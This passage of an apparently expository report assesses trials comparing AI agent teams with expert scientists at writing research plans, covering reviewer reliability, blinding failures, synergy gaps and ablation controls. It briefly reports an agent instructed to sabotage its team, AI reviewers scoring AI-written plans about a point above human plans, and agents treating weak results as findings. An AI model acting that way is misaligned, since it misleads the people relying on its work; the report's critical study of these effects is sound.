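A non-inferiority trial also needs to check that its reviewers can tell a good plan from a bad one. Reviewers who cannot will give both sides similar scores, and the agents will pass even if their plans are worse. This is a real danger with research ideas. When Si and colleagues had half of their reviewers pick out the best and worst quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, agreed 66% of the time in 2021. The organisers can test their reviewers by mixing in a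 few plans that an expert has deliberately spoiled, perhaps by removing a control group. If the spoiled plans score as well as the originals, equal scores for agents and people are only weak evidence that their plans are equally good.

### Analysing by problem and by reviewer

Suppose four reviewers score an agent plan and a human plan for each of eight problems. The analysis by problem, used in the invented trial, gives eight paired differences, one per problem. The analysis by reviewer averages each reviewer's scores for the agent plans and for the human plans across all the problems, which gives four differences, one per reviewer. An advantage that appears in only one analysis may come from a few unusual problems or from one reviewer with strong preferences.

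Si and colleagues analysed their novelty scores in three ways, and the machine ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas each time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the machine ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84 when every review counted separately, and 5.62 and 4.86 when every idea counted once. Individual reviewers rated the machine ideas 0.94 points higher on average.

The machine ideas' advantage in excitement was less certain. It was significant when the researchers treated each review (p = 0.04) or each reviewer (p = 0.01) as one data point, but not when they treated each idea as one (p = 0.08). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were equal, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off. The result depended on the choice of data point, which is another reason to register the main analysis in advance.

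In the same data, the reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. Feasibility therefore needs its own score, because a laboratory that chose plans by overall score could end up with exciting ones that it cannot carry out. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the AI-generated ideas lost their advantage once experts carried out the projects.

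### Eight projects in physics and cosmology

Liu and colleagues tested planning itself on eight projects, for each of which experts supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. One project was to predict the debris that a laser leaves when it shapes ceramic surfaces. Another was to forecast how precisely astronomers must time pulsars, which are rapidly spinning stars, to detect a departure from general relativity.

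For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who routinely worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan without AI. A student from another speciality gave the same starting text to the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and kept each model's first answer. This produced eight human plans and 24 AI plans. Each had a one-sentence background, a one-sentence goal and a method of at most five timed steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans, with instructions to change as little as possible.

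Four of the study's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, reviewed the 32 plans. They knew the general field but not necessarily the topic of each plan, much like a grant panel. For every plan, they first guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. In mid-2026, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same task. The average scores were:

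| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientist | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

Human reviewers gave the AI plans an average score of 3.51 across the three models, almost exactly the same as they gave the human plans. Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human plans, and they preferred the AI plans in all eight projects. The human and AI reviewers gave the human plans nearly the same score, so they disagreed almost entirely about the quality of the AI plans. If the study had used only AI reviewers, it would have appeared to show that models plan clearly better than scientists.

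Eight projects are too few to show that the AI plans are non-inferior to the experts', although the equal averages from the human reviewers seem to support substitution and Liu and colleagues describe the AI plans as "no worse". The observed difference is −0.01 points, but the paper does not give the standard deviation of the paired differences. If it is 0.8, as assumed for the invented trial, the 95% interval runs from −0.68 to +0.66. The data would then be compatible with AI plans that are more than half a point worse, well outside the margin of 0.3.

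The claim could still hold only if the standard deviation were below about 0.35, which is unlikely. In one project, which combined gravitational-wave data with maps of matter in the universe, the human plan scored only 2.4. If the AI plans for that project scored near their overall average, the difference between their score and the human plan's would by itself raise the standard deviation above 0.4.

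That weak plan is also a large part of why the averages are equal. Without it, the human average rises to 3.68, which would be almost 0.2 points higher than the AI average if the AI average stayed near 3.5. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the AI plans' advantage was largest where the human plan was weak. They report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of that correlation is built into the calculation, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score raises the lead whatever the AI wrote. If the AI scores were unrelated to the human scores and varied half as much, the expected correlation would still be about −0.89. The result does show how much a comparison like this depends on the effort people put into their plans.

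The plans also had different strengths, which the overall score doesn't show. Human reviewers scored the scientists' plans 0.26 points higher on methods, and the AI plans 0.17 higher on resources and 0.08 higher on clarity. Feasibility scores were close. A laboratory might reasonably care more about whether the methods suit the question than about how well the plan lists software, and with that weighting the scientists' plans would score higher overall. With eight projects, though, the differences on individual criteria are even less certain than the overall difference.

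### Four plans for one project

Liu and colleagues reprint all four plans for one project, which investigates whether a type of field with mass could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. The human plan describes the work as an internship, with five steps that take 12 to 16 weeks in total. The first step is to derive the basic equations and compare them with the simpler case without mass. Later steps cover numerical solutions and stability.

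The plans from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek take 20, 15 and 12 months, respectively. They cover much of the same physics and also include comparisons with observations and time for publishing the results. ChatGPT's plan names the journal and the conference.

The brief gave no duration or budget, so the four planners designed projects of very different sizes. It's hard to say without knowing who will do the work whether a four-month internship is more feasible than a 20-month programme. The human reviewers preferred the human plan here, but they may have been rewarding its modest scope. A brief should therefore fix the staff, duration and budget.

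The study also did not test teams. One scientist wrote each human plan, and one model wrote each AI plan in a single attempt. An agent team might have noticed that the timetable was too long, and a group of specialists might have fixed the plan that scored 2.4.

### A tougher human baseline

AI proposals do worse against published research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had single agents built on six language models write proposals in four areas of computer science. The agents had access to papers published up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 of the proposals and 96 papers published by human researchers in 2026, without knowing which were which.

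On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The proposals were only 4 points behind on presentation but 20 behind on expected success. Proposals from the best-scoring model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored slightly higher than the papers on soundness and clearly higher on presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

The human experts had an important advantage because they had already done the work described in their papers, and researchers whose ideas fail often have nothing to publish. Some of the 20-point gap therefore reflects hindsight. Several of the models were also small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A fairer baseline would be the plans that researchers wrote before they started, including plans for projects that later failed.

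The researchers also checked whether proposals that resembled no 2026 paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. Reviewers expected these proposals to succeed even less often than those that did resemble a paper. This matters for whether agents can replace experts, because an unfamiliar plan could be either original or impractical. The reviewers' judgments suggest that the unfamiliar plans in this sample were more often impractical, though nobody had yet tried them.

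### When reviewers can tell who wrote the plan

Blinding failed in both of these studies. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-written.

Studies should report the two rates separately. Three quarters of the plans in Liu and colleagues' study came from AI, so a reviewer who labelled every plan as AI-written would have been right 75% of the time without noticing any difference between the plans.

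A simple model shows how much the failure could matter. Suppose that believing a plan is AI-written changes a reviewer's score by b points, whoever really wrote it. Let p_A be the share of AI plans that reviewers think are AI-written, and p_H the share of human plans that they think are. The measured difference between AI and human plans then shifts by:

b × (p_A − p_H)

In the physics study, p_A was 0.79 and p_H was 0.28, a gap of 0.51. If reviewers took 0.3 points off every plan they thought came from a machine, the AI plans would lose about 0.15 points relative to the human ones, half the margin in the invented trial. If reviewers were impressed by AI, the AI plans would gain points instead. With perfect blinding, p_A and p_H would be equal, so the prejudice would affect both groups' average scores equally.

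The value of b is unknown for these reviewers. It can be estimated by showing a separate group of reviewers the same plans with "AI" and "human" labels assigned at random, and telling them afterwards that some labels were false. Any average difference in scores between the labels then comes only from reviewers' beliefs about who wrote the plans. Comparing the scores of plans that the original reviewers labelled "AI" and "human" would not reveal b, because a reviewer who expects machines to plan badly will tend to label bad plans "AI".

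An organiser could use the reasons that reviewers gave to decide which clues to remove. Human reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations or used round numbers in its timetable. They suspected a human when they saw informal jargon such as "blobs", the word "we" or a reference to a project at a particular institute. They sometimes disagreed about whether the same clue indicated AI or a human. Reviewers who work in the same research community may also recognise a colleague's project.

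Models can be much better at identifying who wrote a plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified the author type of all 32 plans correctly, so neither was effectively blind. Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which an AI reviewer scored all the plans before judging who had written them, and it still favoured the AI plans by a point. They report no such check for the human reviewers, who always guessed authorship before scoring. Mixed authorship can also be detectable. Chen and colleagues trained software on artificial examples, and it could tell whether a student team had worked with AI about two thirds of the time.

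Some clues to who wrote a plan are also signs of its quality. The AI reviewers recognised human plans partly by their specific ranges for laser pulse energy and their caution in testing a method on simulations before real data. Removing these details would make human plans harder to identify, but would also remove some of what a good reviewer should reward.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every idea in under 100 words of simple language, with instructions to reduce technical detail. That may do little harm to a brainstormed idea about plastic waste, but it would remove the doses, sample sizes and controls from a research plan. Si and colleagues' approach seems better suited to plans because it changed the style and a person checked the content. But their 50% result came from a small separate test, so a larger trial should still collect guesses from the reviewers who do the scoring.

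### Human teams against agent teams

Hu and colleagues compared AI teams with human teams, but the people weren't experts in the problems. The study recruited 462 participants through university mailing lists and a business school's research pool. Their average age was 28, just over half were students, and 6% had a doctorate or were studying for one. They worked in 114 teams of three or six, and each person received £15 for about an hour. Each team had up to 12 minutes per problem to agree on one idea.

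The agent teams also had three or six members. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or o3. The researchers varied the agents' roles and the rules of discussion. In one version, the agents repeatedly proposed a new idea, rated it against earlier ones and kept the best. Across all versions, the agent teams produced 4,541 usable ideas, compared with 341 from the human teams.

Five trained judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness. The researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two to get a creativity score. Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. The averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.50), which is a very large effect.

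Nearly all of the agents' lead in creativity came from novelty, where they scored 0.53 and the people scored 0.31. On usefulness, the agents scored 0.58 and the people 0.57. The formula multiplies the two ratings, so an idea can score much higher without being more useful. For example, an idea rated 0.3 for novelty and 0.6 for usefulness scores 0.18, and doubling its novelty raises the score to 0.36. The choice of formula doesn't explain the agents' lead, since d was still 1.37 when the researchers added the ratings instead.

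The thousands of ideas were responses to only six problems, so the analysis by problem is more cautious. The agents led on all six, by 0.148 on average, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.19. Six problems were enough because the difference was large and consistent. The result is convincing for quick brainstorming by people like these.

However, the six problems have little in common with research planning. Two were about society (plastic waste and unequal education) and two about business (supply chains and staff who leave). The other two were imaginary: a pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry", and a world where singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health. None required participants to review existing research, choose a control, work within a laboratory's budget or decide what to do if the first experiment failed. The judges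 rated usefulness from a short summary, and nobody tried the ideas.

The study's task probably most resembles the start of a research project, when a group collects hypotheses before checking them. Novelty is valuable then, provided someone competent does the checking. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that agents can supply unusual ideas to a group, but weak evidence that they could write its research plan. The agents' lead also does not depend on teamwork. Single agents beat the human teams easily too, with average scores between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model.

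### Agents on the questions of real research groups

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closer to a comparison with real expert teams, though they tested single agents on whole projects. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, each of which had taken its authors months. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

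The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, so the scores could be too harsh. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider the papers unambiguously poor. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software showed nearly all the same faults.

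At first, the agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats to what they already had.

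Reviewers who saw only the agents' initial proposals might well have rated them equal to the authors' own. A one-page plan shows little about whether the planner will recognise a poor dataset or know when to abandon an approach. These are also planning decisions, but they come after the first results.

A blind comparison could test how each side revises its plan by adding a second round. Once both sides have submitted their plans, the organisers would give them the same disappointing result from a first experiment and ask for a revised plan. Revision also matters for fairness, because proposals in Chen and colleagues' study improved substantially when teams revised them a week later, with or without AI, whereas the models in the physics study had only one attempt.

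## Testing whether the teamwork adds anything

A team of agents can write a good plan even if the teamwork added nothing. A meeting of agents makes many more calls to the language model than a chatbot answering once, and a single agent that used as many calls to draft, check and rewrite might do as well. In Hu and colleagues' brainstorming study, for example, single agents scored nearly as high as teams. If the discussion adds nothing, a laboratory can run one agent instead, which is simpler, and the team's resemblance to a panel of specialists is no reason to trust its plan.

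### The controls

Finding out takes several comparisons, each of which removes one feature of the team and keeps everything else the same.

| Compare the full team with | If the team does better, this helped |
|---|---|
| One agent with the same computing budget | Dividing the work among agents |
| Separate answers merged by a vote | Discussion, beyond having several attempts |
| The best member alone | Combining what the members know |
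| The same team without role descriptions | The simulated specialities |
| The same team without its critic | Criticism |

The single agent and the team should get equal amounts of computation, which is hard to arrange exactly. If a principal investigator agent, three specialists and a critic each speak in three rounds, the team makes 15 calls to the model, so the single agent should also get 15 calls to draft, criticise and revise. Matching tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, is more exact than matching calls, because late speakers in a meeting read everything said before them. When the critic is removed to test its contribution, its three turns should go to another specialist, or the smaller team will also have less computation.

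Voting needs its own control because several attempts beat one even if nobody talks. If three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A team that discusses the questions and gets 78% right has therefore gained nothing from the discussion. Agents can't write a research plan by majority vote, but each can write a plan alone and then vote for the best one.

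### The synergy gap

The comparison with the best member has a standard measure. The synergy gap is how far a team falls short of its best member, as a share of that member's score. If B is the best member's score and T the team's:

synergy gap = (B − T) / B

If the best member answers 80% of questions correctly and the team answers 72%, the gap is (80 − 72) / 80 = 10%. A negative gap means the team did better than its best member. Psychologists who study human groups say a team shows strong synergy when it at least matches its best member, and weak synergy when it only beats the average member.

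The result depends heavily on what "best" means. Suppose the best member gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the other members can answer 10 of those. A team that always listened to whoever was right would score 90%. Compared with that ideal, the team that scored 72% has a gap of (90 − 72) / 90 = 20%.

A percentage gap between plan scores depends on where the scale starts. If a team scores 3.6 and its best member scores 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, the gap is 10%. On a scale relabeled from 0 to 4, the same scores become 2.6 and 3.0, and the gap becomes 13%. For plans, it is safer to report the difference in points, which is 0.4 on both scales.

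### When teams hold their experts back

Pappu, El and colleagues measured this gap in detail in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026). Zou, of the Virtual Lab, is a co-author. Each team had four agents, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order, and answered again separately. The majority's final answer became the team's.

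One set of tasks came from research on human groups and used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In the best known, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. The error is the total distance between each item's place in the team's ranking and its place in NASA's. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning about the items. In some runs they told the team which agent was the expert, and in others they did not. A similar task involves a fire at sea, and a third is a student election, a hidden-profile task in which the right ranking depends on facts that not everyone holds. The average errors, where lower is better, were:

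| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not revealed | Team, expert revealed | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team can fall short of its expert because it doesn't recognise who the expert is or because it doesn't use what the expert knows. Pappu and colleagues separated these causes by comparing results with and without the expert revealed. On the moon task, revealing the expert made no difference, so the whole shortfall of about 10 points came from failing to use the expertise. They conclude that this is generally the main problem. On the election task, revealing the expert removed nearly half of the shortfall, which fits that conclusion less well.

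The teams failed even though the researchers identified the expert and told the other agents to start from its complete ranking and avoid compromising or averaging. When the researchers used software to search for a better message on the moon task, the error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, but the best message included an instruction to copy the expert exactly. The expert alone had an error of 13.6 in that test.

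The transcripts suggest that the gap may arise because teams compromise with their expert instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert declined to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated suits. Another agent acknowledged these "valid points" but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger gaps on the moon task (a correlation of 0.55) and the election task (0.69), while teams that deferred more to the expert had smaller ones. The pattern was similar on the sea task but not statistically significant. These correlations don't establish that compromising causes the gaps. Pappu and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the models compromise because companies train them to be agreeable.

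As teams grew from two to four to eight agents, they compromised more and fell further behind the expert on all three tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was. This is a reason not to add simulated specialists just because they cost little. But compromising also protected the teams from bad advice. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the team's results barely got worse.

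A compromise can do more damage to a research plan than to a ranking. Suppose an expert wants to test one drug on 24 mice, the fewest that can give a clear result, and a colleague wants to test three drugs. If they settle on two drugs with 12 mice each, both experiments may be too small to give a clear result.

### The gaps of 6% to 41%

The study's most quoted result comes from a second set of tasks, five standard tests for language models. They cover general knowledge (MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and mathematics (MATH-500). Here the four members were different models, with no planted expert. They ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 down to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and all of them are now old. The percentages of correct answers, on 100 questions per test, were:

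| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not revealed | Team, expert revealed | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The gaps that Pappu and colleagues report, from 6.3% on MMLU Pro to 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, are measured against the last column, the ideal team that always listens to whoever is right, although the paper describes them as shortfalls against the best member. Against the best single model, the gaps run from 0.6% to 14.3%. On four of the five tests, the team was only half a percentage point to two points behind. It clearly did worse than its best member only in mathematics.

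According to the study's conclusion, these gaps persist even when the team knows who the expert is, but the figures come from teams that did not know. For teams that did, the gaps against the ideal were between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the teams beat their best member on four tests. But the "expert" was whichever agent did best on that particular question, and the researchers needed the answer key to identify it, so nobody could give a team the same hint about an open research problem.

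These results support discussion more strongly than the study's title suggests. The discussing team beat a simple vote on all five tests and doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' abilities on that exam were very unequal, with GPT-5 scoring 29% and the others 12.5% to 15%. The weaker models outvoted GPT-5 in the simple vote, but the discussing team scored nearly as high as GPT-5 alone. Discussion also used more computation than voting, so some of the improvement may come from extra thinking time.

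It is uncertain how much of this carries over to research planning. Every task had a known answer, so an agent could in principle show the others that it was right. A research plan has no known answer to check it against, and two sound plans can conflict. The teams also organised themselves, whereas the Virtual Lab has a principal investigator agent that makes the final decisions. Pappu and colleagues expect current teams to need explicit roles and workflows.

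The team of four experts may be the condition most like the Virtual Lab. Simulated experts that run on one model have the same knowledge by default, so the team has no member who knows more than the others and could be ignored. In the study, four equally informed agents performed about as well as one, with differences small enough to be chance. That would make a team harmless but hard to justify, because it used several times the computation.

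### Teams that write research ideas

Studies in which agents write research ideas are more favourable to teams, but their controls are weaker. Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, built VirSci out of agents that each have the publication record of a real scientist, with the name hidden. A leader recruits collaborators, and the team chooses a topic, proposes ideas, votes on their novelty and writes an abstract. The researchers scored the abstracts by a formula:

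novelty = (distance from older papers × citations of similar newer papers) / distance from newer papers

An abstract scores well if it is unlike past work but similar to highly cited later papers. Novelty was highest with teams of eight and five turns of discussion, and it was lower with larger teams or longer discussions.

Comparing team sizes at the same number of turns isn't fair, because eight agents use twice as much computation as four. Su and colleagues' detailed results allow a fairer comparison, since they measure computation as members times turns. At a total of 24, four agents talking for six turns scored 2.91, while eight talking for three turns scored 3.97. At a total of 16, the scores were 2.00 and 3.67, so the larger team still did better with equal computation. But eight agents who spoke only once scored 3.48, which is higher than four agents achieved with any number of turns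 up to seven, so having more backgrounds on the team seems to have mattered more than letting the agents reply to one another.

The measure is only a rough guide. Its correlation with human ratings of novelty was 0.52, and it doesn't assess whether anyone could carry out the idea. Most of these results came from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was a small model even in 2024.

Su and colleagues also compared VirSci with the AI Scientist, a single-agent system, using GPT-4o for both at similar cost. Ten doctoral students rated the abstracts from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. VirSci scored higher on novelty (5.24 to 4.94), feasibility (4.52 to 4.18) and likely effectiveness (4.95 to 4.77). The gaps are small, and the systems differ in much more than the number of agents.

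Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, came closer to isolating teamwork, and tested whole proposals with a method and an experiment plan. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,000 proposals in each condition, on 20 topics in machine learning. A team had three agents, who talked for four rounds before one of them wrote the proposal. The control was a single agent that reflected on its own drafts. Two AI judges, Qwen3-32B and o1-mini, scored the results from 1 to 10:

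| Condition | Qwen3-32B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Team without a leader | +0.46 | +0.44 |
| Team with a leader | +0.57 | +0.46 |
| Team with mixed disciplines | +0.77 | +0.57 |
| Team with mixed seniority | +0.73 | +0.57 |
| Team of junior researchers | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Most of the improvement in the leader's row also appeared without a leader, although Chen and colleagues call leadership a catalyst. Adding a leader raised the score by 0.11 points according to one judge and 0.02 according to the other. Mixing disciplines or levels of seniority raised it more. Adding members made almost no difference, since teams of three, four and five scored within 0.01 points of each other in discussions of equal length. Longer discussions made the proposals slightly more novel but slightly less workable.

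Two graduate students also preferred the teams' work. They compared 40 pairs of proposals without knowing which came from a team, and chose the team's proposal in 35. That large margin is more persuasive than the fraction of a point by which an AI judge scored the teams higher.

Two features of the design could have widened the gap between the team and the single agent. Chen and colleagues do not describe matching the single agent's computing budget to the team's. The paper's appendix also reprints a prompt, apparently for the single agent, that asks for a proposal "maybe shorter and focused to reflect self-discussion nature". If the single agent did receive this prompt, the researchers told it to write less, and the reviewers may have preferred the team's fuller proposal.

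The evidence for Co-Scientist has a similar weakness. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to compare its output on 11 research goals with that of single models, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. On average, the experts preferred Co-Scientist's output and rated it higher for novelty and impact. But Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses takes far more computation than one answer from o1. A fair comparison would use a single agent that wrote as many hypotheses and picked its best. So the ratings are evidence that the whole system is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs several agents.

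### Teams that choose experiments

A team's ideas can also be judged by having the team test them. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested a team of agents that runs its own computational experiments, such as training a model to predict which drugs are toxic. The agents post proposals to a shared forum, criticise them before using computing time, record failures so that others don't repeat them, and form new groups when progress stops. The team usually has three analysts that propose experiments and six agents that run them. It was compared with Autoresearch, a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was allowed the same number of experiments.

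The clearest result comes from a task on the COVID-19 virus's spike protein, in which both systems tried to improve an existing program that predicts how mutations change the protein's binding to human cells. Over three runs each, the team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the laboratory measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's. Runs of the same system differed by much less than this gap. In all three runs, the team found a useful way to rescale the data that the single agent never found.

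On another task, making a small language model train more efficiently, the team reached a given quality after 34 experiments and the single agent after 65. The single agent eventually caught up, and its result after 83 experiments matched the team's after 71. When both started from a version the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

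The team used more tokens than the single agent. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on which resource is limited. A laboratory that can run only 50 experiments but has plenty of model time should care about progress per experiment, and the team did better by that standard. Testing whether dialogue improves reasoning would also require giving the team and the single agent the same number of tokens.

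Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the team and report that every removal hurt performance on all four tasks. But each removal was tested in a single run, and luck can change the score. On the task of predicting which drugs block hERG, a channel that helps control the heartbeat, the full team scored 0.867 in the run used for comparison but averaged 0.853 over three runs. Agents that worked alone and shared nothing also scored 0.853. On this task, only removing the analysts, which lowered the score to 0.738, had an effect clearly larger than the variation between runs.

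On a different task, predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood, removing the agents' feedback on one another reduced the correlation from 0.873 to 0.714. Removing both the feedback and all shared records reduced it only to 0.784. It would be odd if removing more did less harm, so chance probably plays a part here too. Researchers need several runs per condition in this kind of removal test, called an ablation, before they can say which component matters.

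Team size had no consistent effect, though the largest team never came first. Nine agents did best on the heart-channel task. On a version of the virus task with no existing program to start from, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and fourteen scored 0.506.

### Which tasks suit a team

The mixed results make more sense when the tasks are separated by type. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave a single agent the same total step limit as a whole team, so it was allowed more steps than each team member.

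Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent scored 0.349, and a team in which one agent directed and checked the others scored 0.631, which is 81% higher. The work divides naturally because one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. When the agents never communicated and a program joined their outputs together, they still scored 57% higher than the single agent. Most of the benefit therefore came from working in parallel, and the rest from coordination.

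On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step to look up, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. On web search, office work, programming and command-line tasks, nearly all the teams scored between 19% below and 9% above the single agent. The exception was the team whose agents never communicated, which did 35% worse on web search.

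Two patterns matter for planning research. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, so better models may leave less for a team to add. Kim and colleagues' formula explains only 37% of the variation in results, so this threshold is a rule of thumb. Supervision also limited the spread of mistakes. They estimated from the agents' logs that coordination failures multiplied wasted work 17-fold when agents worked independently and about 4-fold under a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

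A research plan has parts of both types. Six agents can easily split a literature review on six interferons, but choosing the controls is harder to divide because they depend on the mouse strain, which depends on the hypothesis. A sensible design might use several agents to gather evidence and one to write the plan. A trial could compare this with a full meeting.

The choice of model could matter as much as how the team is arranged. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 models play economic games about sharing and coordination, then work in teams on scientific data. Models that cooperated better in the games produced better reports, after allowing for general ability. A team that fails with one model may therefore succeed with another that is no more knowledgeable.

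### Role descriptions and critics

*Principled Personas* (2025) sets a minimal test for the Virtual Lab's premise that roles draw out useful knowledge. A model described as an expert in the subject should do no worse than the same model with no description. The measure is the score with the description minus the score without it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that giving a model an expert persona consistently lowered its scores on tests of knowledge such as MMLU, but improved its results on safety and on tasks scored by human preference. The paper recommends leaving out expert personas where accuracy depends on recalling facts.

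That combination is a problem for research plans, because a simulated immunologist might write a plan that reviewers like better but that contains more factual errors. Still, answering test questions accurately is a different skill from planning, and a role may help by directing attention to a neglected part of the problem. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since teams built from the same model gained or lost most of their advantage depending on which scientists they played. But the gain from mixed disciplines could also come from style, and telling a model that it is a junior researcher may simply make it less ambitious.

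A trial could separate these explanations with a placebo. One team's agents would be described as suitable specialists, another's would get no descriptions, and a third's would be described as specialists from irrelevant fields, such as a marine biologist and a tax lawyer for a problem in immunology. If the irrelevant specialists did as well as the suitable ones, the benefit would come from variety rather than relevant expertise. Reviewers should count factual errors separately from their overall score, because the descriptions might improve one and worsen the other.

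There is less evidence on critics. In VirSci, adding a step in which agents compared their ideas with existing papers and voted raised the novelty score by about 6%. But that score partly measures distance from existing papers, which the agents were already checking in that step. Gao and colleagues removed feedback, which is closer to removing a critic, but their result is uncertain because it comes from single runs.

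Researchers could test the critic's contribution directly by giving the team draft plans in which an expert has planted a flaw, such as a missing control group. In half of the runs, another specialist would replace the critic. The researchers would record whether any agent noticed the flaw and, separately, whether the final plan corrected it. They need both counts because agents can accept a criticism without acting on it, as they mostly did in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

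## Scoring the plans

A funder learns little from a score of 3 out of 5 unless the reviewers mean the same thing by it. One reviewer may give a 3 to a sound but dull plan, and another may give it to an original plan that has no control group. With a rubric (a written list of criteria), every reviewer looks for the same features and records which are missing.

### Writing the criteria

Whoever owns the problem, such as the head of the laboratory that would run the experiments, should set the criteria before anyone writes a plan. Otherwise reviewers can shift their standard to suit a plan they like. Lee and colleagues worked in this order when they built Into the Unknown, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 15 open problems in computational science. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and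 stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into detailed task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line.

Their 112 corrections show what tends to go wrong in a first draft. One draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version required it on at least four of the five, and defined improvement as reaching the older methods' accuracy with at most half the measurements. In another draft item, the scientist replaced a particular software setting with the physical condition behind it, that an isolated atom has zero energy.

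A rubric for research plans needs the same kinds of correction. "Adequate sample size" could become "enough animals to detect a 30% difference with 80% power". "Uses a t-test" could become "uses a statistical test that suits the stated comparison", so a planner who picks another valid test loses no points.

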